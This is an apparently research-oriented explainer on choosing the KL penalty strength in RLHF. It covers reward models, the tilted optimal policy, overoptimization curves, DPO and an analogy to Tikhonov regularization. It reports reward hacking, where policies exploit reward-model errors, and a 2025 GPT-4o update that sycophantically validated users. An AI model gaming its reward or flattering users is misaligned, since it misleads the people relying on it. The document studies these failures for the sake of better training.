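# Choosing the KL penalty strength when fine-tuning against a learned reward model

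## The KL penalty and why its strength is hard to choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model toward answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The score only estimates quality. If training optimizes the score hard enough, the language model drifts into text that scores well but that nobody would want to read, so most implementations subtract a penalty for departing from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a coefficient, β, which the practitioner must choose.

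If β is too small, the language model can exploit errors in the reward model, but too large a value wastes the training because the language model barely changes. Mathematicians who reconstruct images or signals from noisy measurements face a similar choice and have developed rules for making it. Whether those rules can guide the choice of β depends on what the penalty does and on what anyone can observe during training.

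### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application, started with a language model that had already learned to summarize Reddit posts from examples. Human evaluators picked the better summary in each pair they saw. From these choices, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a given summary was the better one, then used its output as the reward for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

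The usual statistical link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y1 to y2 with probability

σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r̂(x, y). Training lowers the average of −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons, which pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. This loss depends only on the gaps between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding a constant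 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference, so a raw score of 4.2 means nothing by itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with y. At each step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reference policy, π0, is the model before reinforcement learning. It has usually had supervised training on instructions and good answers, so its text is fluent and mostly sensible.

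### Distance from the reference policy

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π0(y)), summing over all answers y.

The KL divergence measures how much more likely the new policy's answers are than they were under the original policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

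Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A fine-tuned policy that answers A 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Always answering A gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum in this example. The divergence is larger when the policy shifts toward answers the reference rarely gives. If the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time, raising it to 50% gives a divergence of 1.61 nats, and always answering A gives 4.61.

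Real answers contain many tokens (the word pieces that a language model emits one at a time), and the log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for a KL divergence of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another, with continuations only 24 tokens long. At 10 nats, answers sampled from the tuned policy are about 22,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference policy, measured as a geometric average. It is infeasible to sum over all possible texts, so the training code samples answers from π and averages their log ratios.

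### The penalized objective and its optimum

Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training set and answers from π. The form comes from optimal control, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, and Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to apply it to language models. They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the answers varied, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their writing-style tasks it also had to preserve coherence and relevance, because the labellers were judging only style. The second reason is the one that bears on reward-model error. The others are a complication, since a β that guards well against that error need not be the one that gives the best prose.

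The objective has an exact solution with a short derivation. Fix a prompt and define a new distribution

q(y) = π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = β·ln(q(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z. Put that in place of r̂ in the objective and the π0 terms cancel:

E[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖q).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q. Lambert derives the result this way in *Lecture 10*, and Zhao reaches it with Lagrange multipliers. The name "tilted policy" suits q because q multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r̂/β) and rescales.

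As β goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and q approaches π0, so training changes nothing. As β goes to zero, q concentrates on the highest-scoring answer that π0 can produce. This restriction excludes very little for a language model, which gives nearly every string of text some probability, however small. In the two-answer example, where A scores one point above B, the tilted policy answers A 52.5% of the time at β = 10, 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

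Real training only approximates q. In one experiment where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their policy still fell well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though more training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves therefore depends on the length of the run as well as on β.

One can also limit the KL divergence directly instead of choosing a coefficient. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximizes the expected score subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K, where K is a KL budget in nats. The coefficient β is then the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint, the rate at which the maximum expected score rises per additional nat of budget. A smaller β corresponds to a larger budget, and choosing either determines the other.

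### Why a coefficient does not transfer between reward models

The tilted policy q depends on r̂ and β only through the ratio r̂/β, so multiplying both by the same constant leaves q unchanged. A coefficient of 0.1 with scores that have a standard deviation of 1 is therefore the same penalty as 0.5 with scores five times as spread out. Reusing 0.1 with the more spread-out scores would make the penalty five times too weak.

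Reward models differ in scale, partly because the Bradley–Terry loss ties the size of the score gaps to how consistent the labellers are. Aouad and colleagues analyse a version of Bradley–Terry that divides the difference in true quality by a noise scale before applying σ. A reward model fitted to such labels in the standard way learns quality divided by that noise scale, so doubling the noise halves the score gaps and, at an unchanged β, doubles the effective penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by contrast, used simulated labellers that never chose at random, and they recentred and rescaled the scores after the experiments to make different reward models comparable.

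Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on answers from the reference policy. This removes most of the problem of units, though probably not all of it. They computed the variance over all prompts together, so it includes differences in average score between prompts, which cancel out of both the tilted policy and the Bradley–Terry model. Two reward models with the same overall variance can therefore tilt the policy by different amounts. Equal variance also doesn't determine how high the rarest answers score, which matters a great deal when β is small. A KL budget avoids the problem of units entirely, because rescaling r̂ does not change which policy maximizes it within a given number of nats.

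### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The score r̂ is the proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward r, the true quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) attributes the gap between them to noise in the annotations and randomness in reward model training. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, following a talk by the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, adds that a reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences exactly and may overfit the comparisons it is trained on. Nobody observes the gold reward in ordinary use, so experimenters substitute a larger reward model for the human. Gao and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model label all the comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and could then score any policy with both the large model and the smaller ones.

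Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where performance improves on the training examples but worsens on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy's proxy reward keeps rising on fresh prompts too, so evaluating it on held-out prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

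A toy example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A prompt has three possible answers: an ordinary one, a good one and a glitch, perhaps a string of rare tokens. The reference policy produces them 89.9%, 10% and 0.1% of the time. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two answers correctly but gives the glitch +2. Training could easily leave this error uncorrected, since labellers would see the glitch about once in a thousand answers. The tilted policy then behaves as follows.

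| β | KL (nats) | Good answer | Glitch | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 54% | 7% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 2.66 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −1.99 |

Gold reward peaks near β = 0.4. When β has fallen to 0.25, the policy is worse than the initial policy, even though it gives the good answer more often than in any other row of the table. The proxy column doesn't show where gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in real language models.

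### The selection problem

The steady climb of the proxy column holds for any reward model. Write t for 1/β, so that t grows as the penalty weakens. Differentiating the tilted policy gives, for each prompt,

d E[r̂]/dt = Var(r̂) and d E[r]/dt = Cov(r, r̂),

with the variance and covariance taken over the answers that the tilted policy currently produces. A variance is never negative. Proxy reward therefore goes up, or at worst stays level, every time β goes down, and anyone who picked β by proxy reward would always end at zero.

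Gold reward improves as long as its covariance with r̂, averaged over prompts, is positive, meaning that higher-scoring answers tend to be better. It peaks where that average reaches zero. This condition describes the best β exactly, but using it requires gold rewards for answers from a policy that fine-tuning has already changed, and a training run supplies only r̂.

The reward model's accuracy on its own data is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a reward model trained on samples from the reference policy faces a large distribution shift once the policy has moved far from it. In the toy case, the reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of what the reference policy produces, so its accuracy on held-out comparisons would look close to perfect even though the tilt multiplies its one error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*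 relates smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking (the exploitation of such errors), but gives no number for setting the penalty.

Production systems have the same difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as one of its reward signals, and that offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was off. The episode shows that a model can do well on benchmarks and A/B tests and still have to be withdrawn, but it isn't evidence about β in particular, because the update used several reward signals.

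Even a well-chosen β does not correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it only limits how far the policy can follow a wrong score. Lambert finds overoptimization much less of a problem when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, and many 2026 training recipes for such tasks drop the penalty. The penalty is still the most common safeguard with a learned reward model, but there is little advice on how strong to make it. Zhao concludes that the best value is "empirical" for direct preference optimization, a related method that uses the same coefficient without a separate reward model.

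A rule that improves on trial and error needs information besides the proxy reward. Morozov's discrepancy principle, the oldest of the rules from inverse problems, would require an estimate of the size of the reward model's error. The L-curve method uses only the shape of a trade-off, in this case a bend in the curve of proxy reward against KL as β varies. Preference labels held out from the reward model's training would allow some form of cross-validation. Aouad and colleagues derive a KL budget solely from the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, which limits how much the model can have learned. The most direct information is the gold reward itself, measured at several values of β by people or by a larger reward model in their place. Using people would take the most work, because they would have to judge fresh answers from every policy tested.

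## How gold reward depends on the coefficient

The best β is the one that maximizes gold reward. For tilted policies, this is where the covariance of gold and proxy reward, averaged over prompts, changes from positive to negative as β decreases. Real training runs follow this condition only loosely, so finding their best β requires experiments.

### The covariance condition

The condition follows from the formula for the tilted policy. Fix a prompt and let π_t be the tilted policy at t = 1/β, so that

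ln π_t(y) = ln π0(y) + t·r̂(y) − ln Z(t).

The derivative of ln Z(t) is E[r̂], the average proxy reward of the current policy, which gives

dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) · (r̂(y) − E[r̂]).

When the penalty weakens a little, every answer that scores above the current average becomes more likely, and every answer below it becomes less likely. Multiplying both sides by r(y) and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which gold reward changes:

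dE[r]/dt = E[r·r̂] − E[r]·E[r̂] = Cov(r, r̂).

The covariance also equals half the average of (r1 − r2)·(r̂1 − r̂2) over random pairs of answers from the current policy. This product is positive when the reward model orders the pair correctly and negative when it orders the pair wrongly. Accuracy weights all pairs equally, but this average weights them by the size of the product, so a few wrongly ordered pairs with large gaps can outweigh many correctly ordered ones.

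Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for soft best-of-n, a sampling method that draws n answers from the reference policy and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the change of sign in words. Early in training, high proxy reward goes with real quality, but strong optimization then pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered.

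A covariance of zero marks a turning point, which need not be the best one. Gold reward can have several turning points, even when it is bounded. A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues rules this out, but an example with four answers contradicts it. The answers have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the reference policy, the second is a thousand times rarer than the first, the third a million times rarer than the second, and the fourth a billion times rarer than the third. As t grows, the tilted policy concentrates on each answer in turn. If their gold rewards are 0, 1, −1 and 2, gold reward rises, falls and rises again. Published experimental curves mostly show a single hump, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

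The same calculation gives the distance travelled. For a tilted policy the KL divergence is t·E[r̂] − ln Z(t), and its derivative is t·Var(r̂). One more nat therefore buys β units of proxy reward, in line with β's role as a Lagrange multiplier, and β·Cov(r, r̂)/Var(r̂) units of gold reward. The gain in gold reward is β times the slope of a regression of gold on proxy among the policy's current answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, write out the KL and the gold reward as explicit sums for one prompt with a finite list of answers. Anyone who knows π0, r̂ and r for each answer can then trace the whole curve without training anything. (Their printed sum for gold reward has a stray factor of 1/β.)

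Close to the reference policy the curve has a simple shape. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the approximation KL ≈ t²·Var(r̂)/2 for small t. The gain in gold reward is then about t·Cov(r, r̂), and eliminating t leaves

gain ≈ ρ·s·√(2K),

where K is the KL divergence, ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and s is the standard deviation of gold reward there. Any reward model with a positive correlation therefore starts by improving the policy, and the improvement grows with the square root of the KL. Aouad and colleagues prove a matching ceiling. In their model, where the gold rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) carries a bound of this kind over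 from proxy to gold reward and finds that overestimation by the proxy eats into the improvement.

### Gaussian error never produces a peak

Suppose that r and r̂ are jointly Gaussian under the reference policy, with standard deviations s and ŝ and a positive correlation ρ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(t·r̂) and normalizing shifts the mean of r̂ by t·ŝ² and leaves its variance unchanged. The tilt depends only on an answer's proxy score, so the distribution of r given r̂ stays the same, and the mean of r shifts by t·ρ·s·ŝ. The covariance of r and r̂ is ρ·s·ŝ at every t, so gold reward keeps rising as t grows, and the best β is zero however weak the correlation. The formula ρ·s·√(2K) is then exact at any distance from the reference policy.

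Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy is the gold reward r plus independent Gaussian noise, and r is also Gaussian, then an answer's expected gold reward rises linearly with its proxy score, with slope Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(noise)). Noise with the same variance as r halves the gain from each extra point of proxy reward, but no amount of noise makes the slope negative. Their measured gold reward curves rise and then fall, so the reward models' errors must have had some other structure.

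The size of the reward model's error is not enough to set β. Two reward models can have equally large errors on the reference policy's answers while one has a best β well above zero and the other has none. The best β also depends on how the error behaves among the highest-scoring answers, where even an error independent of quality can do harm if its distribution has heavy tails.

### How one rare answer sets the peak

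In the glitch example, gold reward peaked near β = 0.4. A variant illustrates the effect of the covariance. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.7, a good one with probability 0.299 and a bad one with probability 0.001. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2.

| β | KL (nats) | Good answer | Bad answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Covariance |
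|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 62% | 3.6% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 67% | 12% | 1.03 | 0.42 | −0.50 |
| 1/3 | 3.45 | 41% | 55% | 2.05 | −0.69 | −1.47 |

The covariance reaches zero at β = 0.695. It equals p1·p2 − 6·p3·(p1 + p2), where p1, p2 and p3 are the current probabilities of the ordinary, good and bad answers. The 6 is the product of two gaps, since the reward model puts the bad answer 3 points above the ordinary one when it is actually 2 points worse, and 2 points above the good one when it is actually 3 points worse. Among pairs of different answers from the reference policy, the reward model orders 99.5% correctly. At the peak of gold reward it still orders 86% correctly, even though weakening the penalty any further lowers gold reward. A practitioner who kept weakening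 the penalty until accuracy on fresh samples dropped toward 50% would weaken it far too much.

The best β also depends on how likely the reference policy is to give the bad answer, which is hard to measure. If the bad answer were ten times rarer and the good answer took up the lost probability, the best β would fall to 0.44 and the gold reward at the peak would rise from 0.55 to 0.74. A sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy would contain about one bad answer in the original example and most likely none in the other, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart from that sample.

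An example in Zhu and colleagues shows how a reward model can score an answer too highly when the answer is rare in its training data. Three answers have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second answers but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the maximum-likelihood fit puts the third answer infinitely far above the first, because that comparison is the only data on the third answer. The tilted policy then always chooses the third answer, for any positive β. In practice the gap stays finite because reward model training is stopped, so the right β depends partly on how long that training ran.

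### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues measured the curve in language models, using the setup of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies that scored near chance. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters.

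They optimized against each proxy with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with best-of-n, which samples n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They used no KL penalty with PPO in any experiment but one. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

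With d = √KL, and with gold reward counted from the reference policy's average, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b, which the original paper calls α and β, differ between the two methods and between reward models. The researchers found both forms by trying alternatives, so a good fit to the same data is only weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n form is stronger, because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and new results up to n = 60,000 then fell close to its predictions.

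The researchers say the reinforcement-learning curve probably fails near the reference policy. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, while the square-root approximation above gives a finite slope for tilted policies. The researchers tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new curve extrapolated substantially worse.

For best-of-n, both constants varied smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of a worked for all sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy curve to Gaussian noise, which lowers the gain without reversing it. They attribute b mostly to failures on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Training on more comparisons also helped, although the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

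KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, so a peak at 8 nats under best-of-n can't be used to set a KL budget for PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

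### Where the fitted curves peak

For best-of-n, setting the derivative a − 2b·d to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), which is a²/(4b²) nats. Its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's position in d.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), or K* = exp(2a/b − 2) nats,

and its height is b·d*.

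K*, the KL at which gold reward peaks, depends exponentially on a/b, so it is very sensitive to both constants. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, K* is e³, or about 20 nats. Raising b to 0.5 lowers it to e², or about 7.4 nats. When a/b is near 2.5, a 1% error in either a or b moves K* by about 5%. For best-of-n, a 1% error in b moves the peak by only about 2%.

The reward lost by missing the peak is more moderate. Substituting into the curve shows that a policy stopped at u times the optimal d keeps a fraction u·(1 − ln u) of the best possible gain, whatever a and b are. Half the optimal KL keeps 95% of the gain and a quarter keeps 85%. Twice the optimal KL keeps 92%, four times keeps 61%, and 7.4 times keeps none. In the example, someone who believes b = 0.5 when it is really 0.4 stops at 7.4 nats and loses 9% of the achievable gain. Someone who makes the opposite mistake loses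 18%. A practitioner who is unsure of b should therefore lean toward the smaller KL, though the numbers for very small KL are less reliable because the curve fits worst there.

A fit is most useful when all the measurements come from before the peak, while gold reward is still rising. Someone who has measured gold reward on both sides of the peak can read off the best KL directly and hardly needs a formula. But before the peak, the gold reward curve has only begun to bend, so small measurement errors become sizeable errors in b, which the exponential then enlarges. Gao and colleagues tested extrapolation from small to larger KL for both methods, but only the best-of-n prediction was made in advance.

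### Whether the penalty does more than stop the run early

The curves above come from unpenalized runs measured at successive KL distances from the reference policy. They can guide the choice of a penalty only if a penalized policy at K nats gets as much gold reward as an unpenalized one does when it reaches K nats during training.

Gao and colleagues tested this with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, varying only the coefficient. Larger coefficients made the KL level off earlier. But when they plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for different coefficients overlapped, so the penalty had no measurable effect on gold reward at a given KL. They therefore compared its effect to early stopping. The penalty did raise proxy reward at a given KL, as expected from an objective that trades one against the other. Because gold reward did not rise too, the gap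 between proxy and gold reward widened, and the researchers left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

On this evidence, a practitioner could reach a chosen KL equally well by setting β or by monitoring the KL and stopping the run there. The researchers warn, however, that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This slows the drift from the reference policy, and the researchers could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. With another algorithm, the explicit penalty might matter more.

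### From a fitted curve to a coefficient

A curve of gold reward against KL shows the best KL but not the β that produces it. For tilted policies, β equals the slope of the curve of proxy reward against KL, so the slope at the best KL gives the β to use. The learned reward model computes proxy reward, so this step needs no further human labels.

Suppose proxy reward grows as c·√K, which is exact for Gaussian scores. The slope is then c/(2√K). With c = 1, a peak at 20 nats corresponds to β = 0.11 and a peak at 7.4 nats to β = 0.18. A coefficient 1.6 times too small therefore makes the KL from the reference policy 2.7 times too large.

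The straight line in √K is only approximate for real reward models. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, but they found no satisfactory formula for it, and their line through the best-of-n scores extrapolated badly. Estimating the local slope from a few runs on either side of the target KL is safer than relying on a formula. Those runs should include the penalty, because it changes the proxy curve, and they should be long enough for the KL to settle. A short run ends closer to the reference policy than the tilted policy for its β is, and the slope there overstates the coefficient that would hold the policy in place. Someone who needs several penalized runs anyway can skip the slope, plot the final KL against β and read off the coefficient that gives K*.

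### Direct alignment methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward gives β·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Putting this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy and β. The covariance calculation does not carry over directly, because DPO has no separate reward model that stays fixed while β varies.

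In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss respectively, and tried seven values of β for each. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As β fell and the KL grew, this win rate still rose at first and then fell under all three losses. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO.

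The length of the run also mattered. With loose penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate after 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL continued to grow. Choosing β by the final result alone would reject some coefficients that had produced a better model earlier in the run.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning curve d·(a − b·ln d) to these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall in win rate as d increases but don't distinguish between these two formulas, which can put the peak in different places when it has to be extrapolated.

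Easily available statistics did not help find the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared within each model size. The researchers attribute the problem to the loss, which leaves answers outside the data almost unconstrained. If a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first two, DPO assigns the same loss to a policy that splits its probability between those two and to one that gives nearly all of it to the third. As in the example from Zhu and colleagues, the problem comes from answers that rarely appear in the comparisons.

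### Replications and revisions since 2025

Khalaf and colleagues reproduced the hump for best-of-n with newer, openly available models. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some runs with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimization appeared, gold reward rose and then fell as n grew. They also built an algorithm that searches for the point where the covariance is zero, though it must first be calibrated once with gold scores for a sample of answers. In a synthetic test where proxy and gold reward disagreed only on the top 5% of answers, tuning the strength of selection still raised gold reward by about 10% over plain best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

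Other results suggest that the best KL is not a fixed property of a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a regularizer that keeps the policy to answers resembling the reward model's training data. With the KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to the reference policy. The other regularizer avoided overoptimization at larger KL values. The same increase in KL is evidently less risky when the policy moves toward answers that resemble the training data, but KL divergence does not measure this resemblance.

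*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also found that similar KL values can come with different amounts of overoptimization at different model sizes. It studied an objective that rewards varied output and has no penalty toward the reference policy. At 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL grew steadily without immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion, similar KL values came with severe overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for different policy sizes, but they compared only two sizes and used a different objective. A KL budget that worked for one model therefore needs to be rechecked on another.

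The early-stopping result has held up better in practice than in theory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance. In the paper's experiments, periodically resetting the reference policy during training made the reward model more accurate on the resulting policies' outputs and improved the summaries. Penalizing the size of the training gradient, with no KL penalty, did better still. These results suggest that something other than β and the KL matters. If quality depends on how the policy reaches a given KL, then gold reward is not a function of the KL alone, and a curve measured with one training method will mislead users of another.

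In the most recent sweep over β, which tested five coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest gold rating. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges that read two stories and name the better one. These judges supplied fresh preferences throughout training to an online version of DPO, and a 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002 on the Elo scale (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess). The rise was not perfectly regular, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

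This is consistent with a hump-shaped curve whose peak lies at a higher KL. The recorded KL at those peak ratings was only 0.06 at the largest coefficient and 0.89 at the smallest, far below the distances in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The KL records were smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues decline to derive a safe limit from them. The sweep is good evidence that a coefficient of 0.1 was too high in their setup, but it doesn't show how far below 0.002 the coefficient could go.

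Their other runs, with the coefficient fixed at 0.02, did overoptimize as a result of longer training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that answered directly produced smaller declines on average, although they were less accurate on held-out comparisons. The gold judge is also an imperfect stand-in for readers. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating was highest, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. A person choosing β by reading the stories would probably have marked them down for this.

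## Reading the KL penalty as Tikhonov regularization

In an inverse problem, you work out what produced a set of measurements. A CT scanner records how much X-ray radiation passes through a body, and software computes the tissue densities that explain the readings. Small errors in the readings can cause enormous errors in the computed densities, so mathematicians add a penalty. Their rules for choosing its strength rely on features of inverse problems, and fine-tuning against a reward model shares only some of those features.

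### Small singular values amplify noise

A linear inverse problem has the form Au = y, where u is the unknown, y the exact measurements and A a linear map. *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical definition of an ill-posed problem, which goes back to Jacques Hadamard. A problem is ill-posed if it fails any of three conditions: a solution exists for all possible data, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on the data. In practice, most of the difficulty comes from a lack of continuity.

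A system with two unknowns shows the difficulty. Suppose A multiplies one unknown by 1 and the other by 0.01. These factors are the singular values of A, which measure how strongly each component of the unknown affects the data. If the truth is (1, 1), the exact measurements are (1, 0.01). If the second measurement has an error of 0.05, it becomes 0.06. Dividing each measurement by its singular value then gives (1, 6) instead of (1, 1), because the inversion multiplies the error by 100.

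Strictly speaking, this system is ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed, because the amplification never exceeds 100. Ill-posed problems have infinitely many singular values that shrink toward zero, so the amplification has no limit. Differentiation is the standard example in Clason (2020), *Regularization of Inverse Problems*. The nth singular value in that problem is 2/((2n − 1)π), so differentiating a noisy curve amplifies the noise in the 100th component about 313 times.

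### The Tikhonov solution

Tikhonov regularization replaces plain inversion with the minimization of

½‖Au − yδ‖² + (α/2)‖u‖²,

where yδ is the noisy measurement, at most δ away from y. The difference Au − yδ is the residual, and its size is the misfit. For a component with singular value σ, the minimizer is

σ·yδ/(σ² + α) = [σ²/(σ² + α)] · (yδ/σ).

The bracket is the filter factor, the fraction of the plain inversion that survives. It is close to 1 when σ² is far above α and close to 0 when σ² is far below it. Tikhonov regularization therefore leaves well-measured components almost alone and suppresses poorly measured ones. In the two-component system it gives:

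| α | Strong component | Filter factor, weak component | Noise left in weak component | Bias in weak component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.19 | −0.96 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.005 | −1.00 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | −1.00 | 0.0006 |

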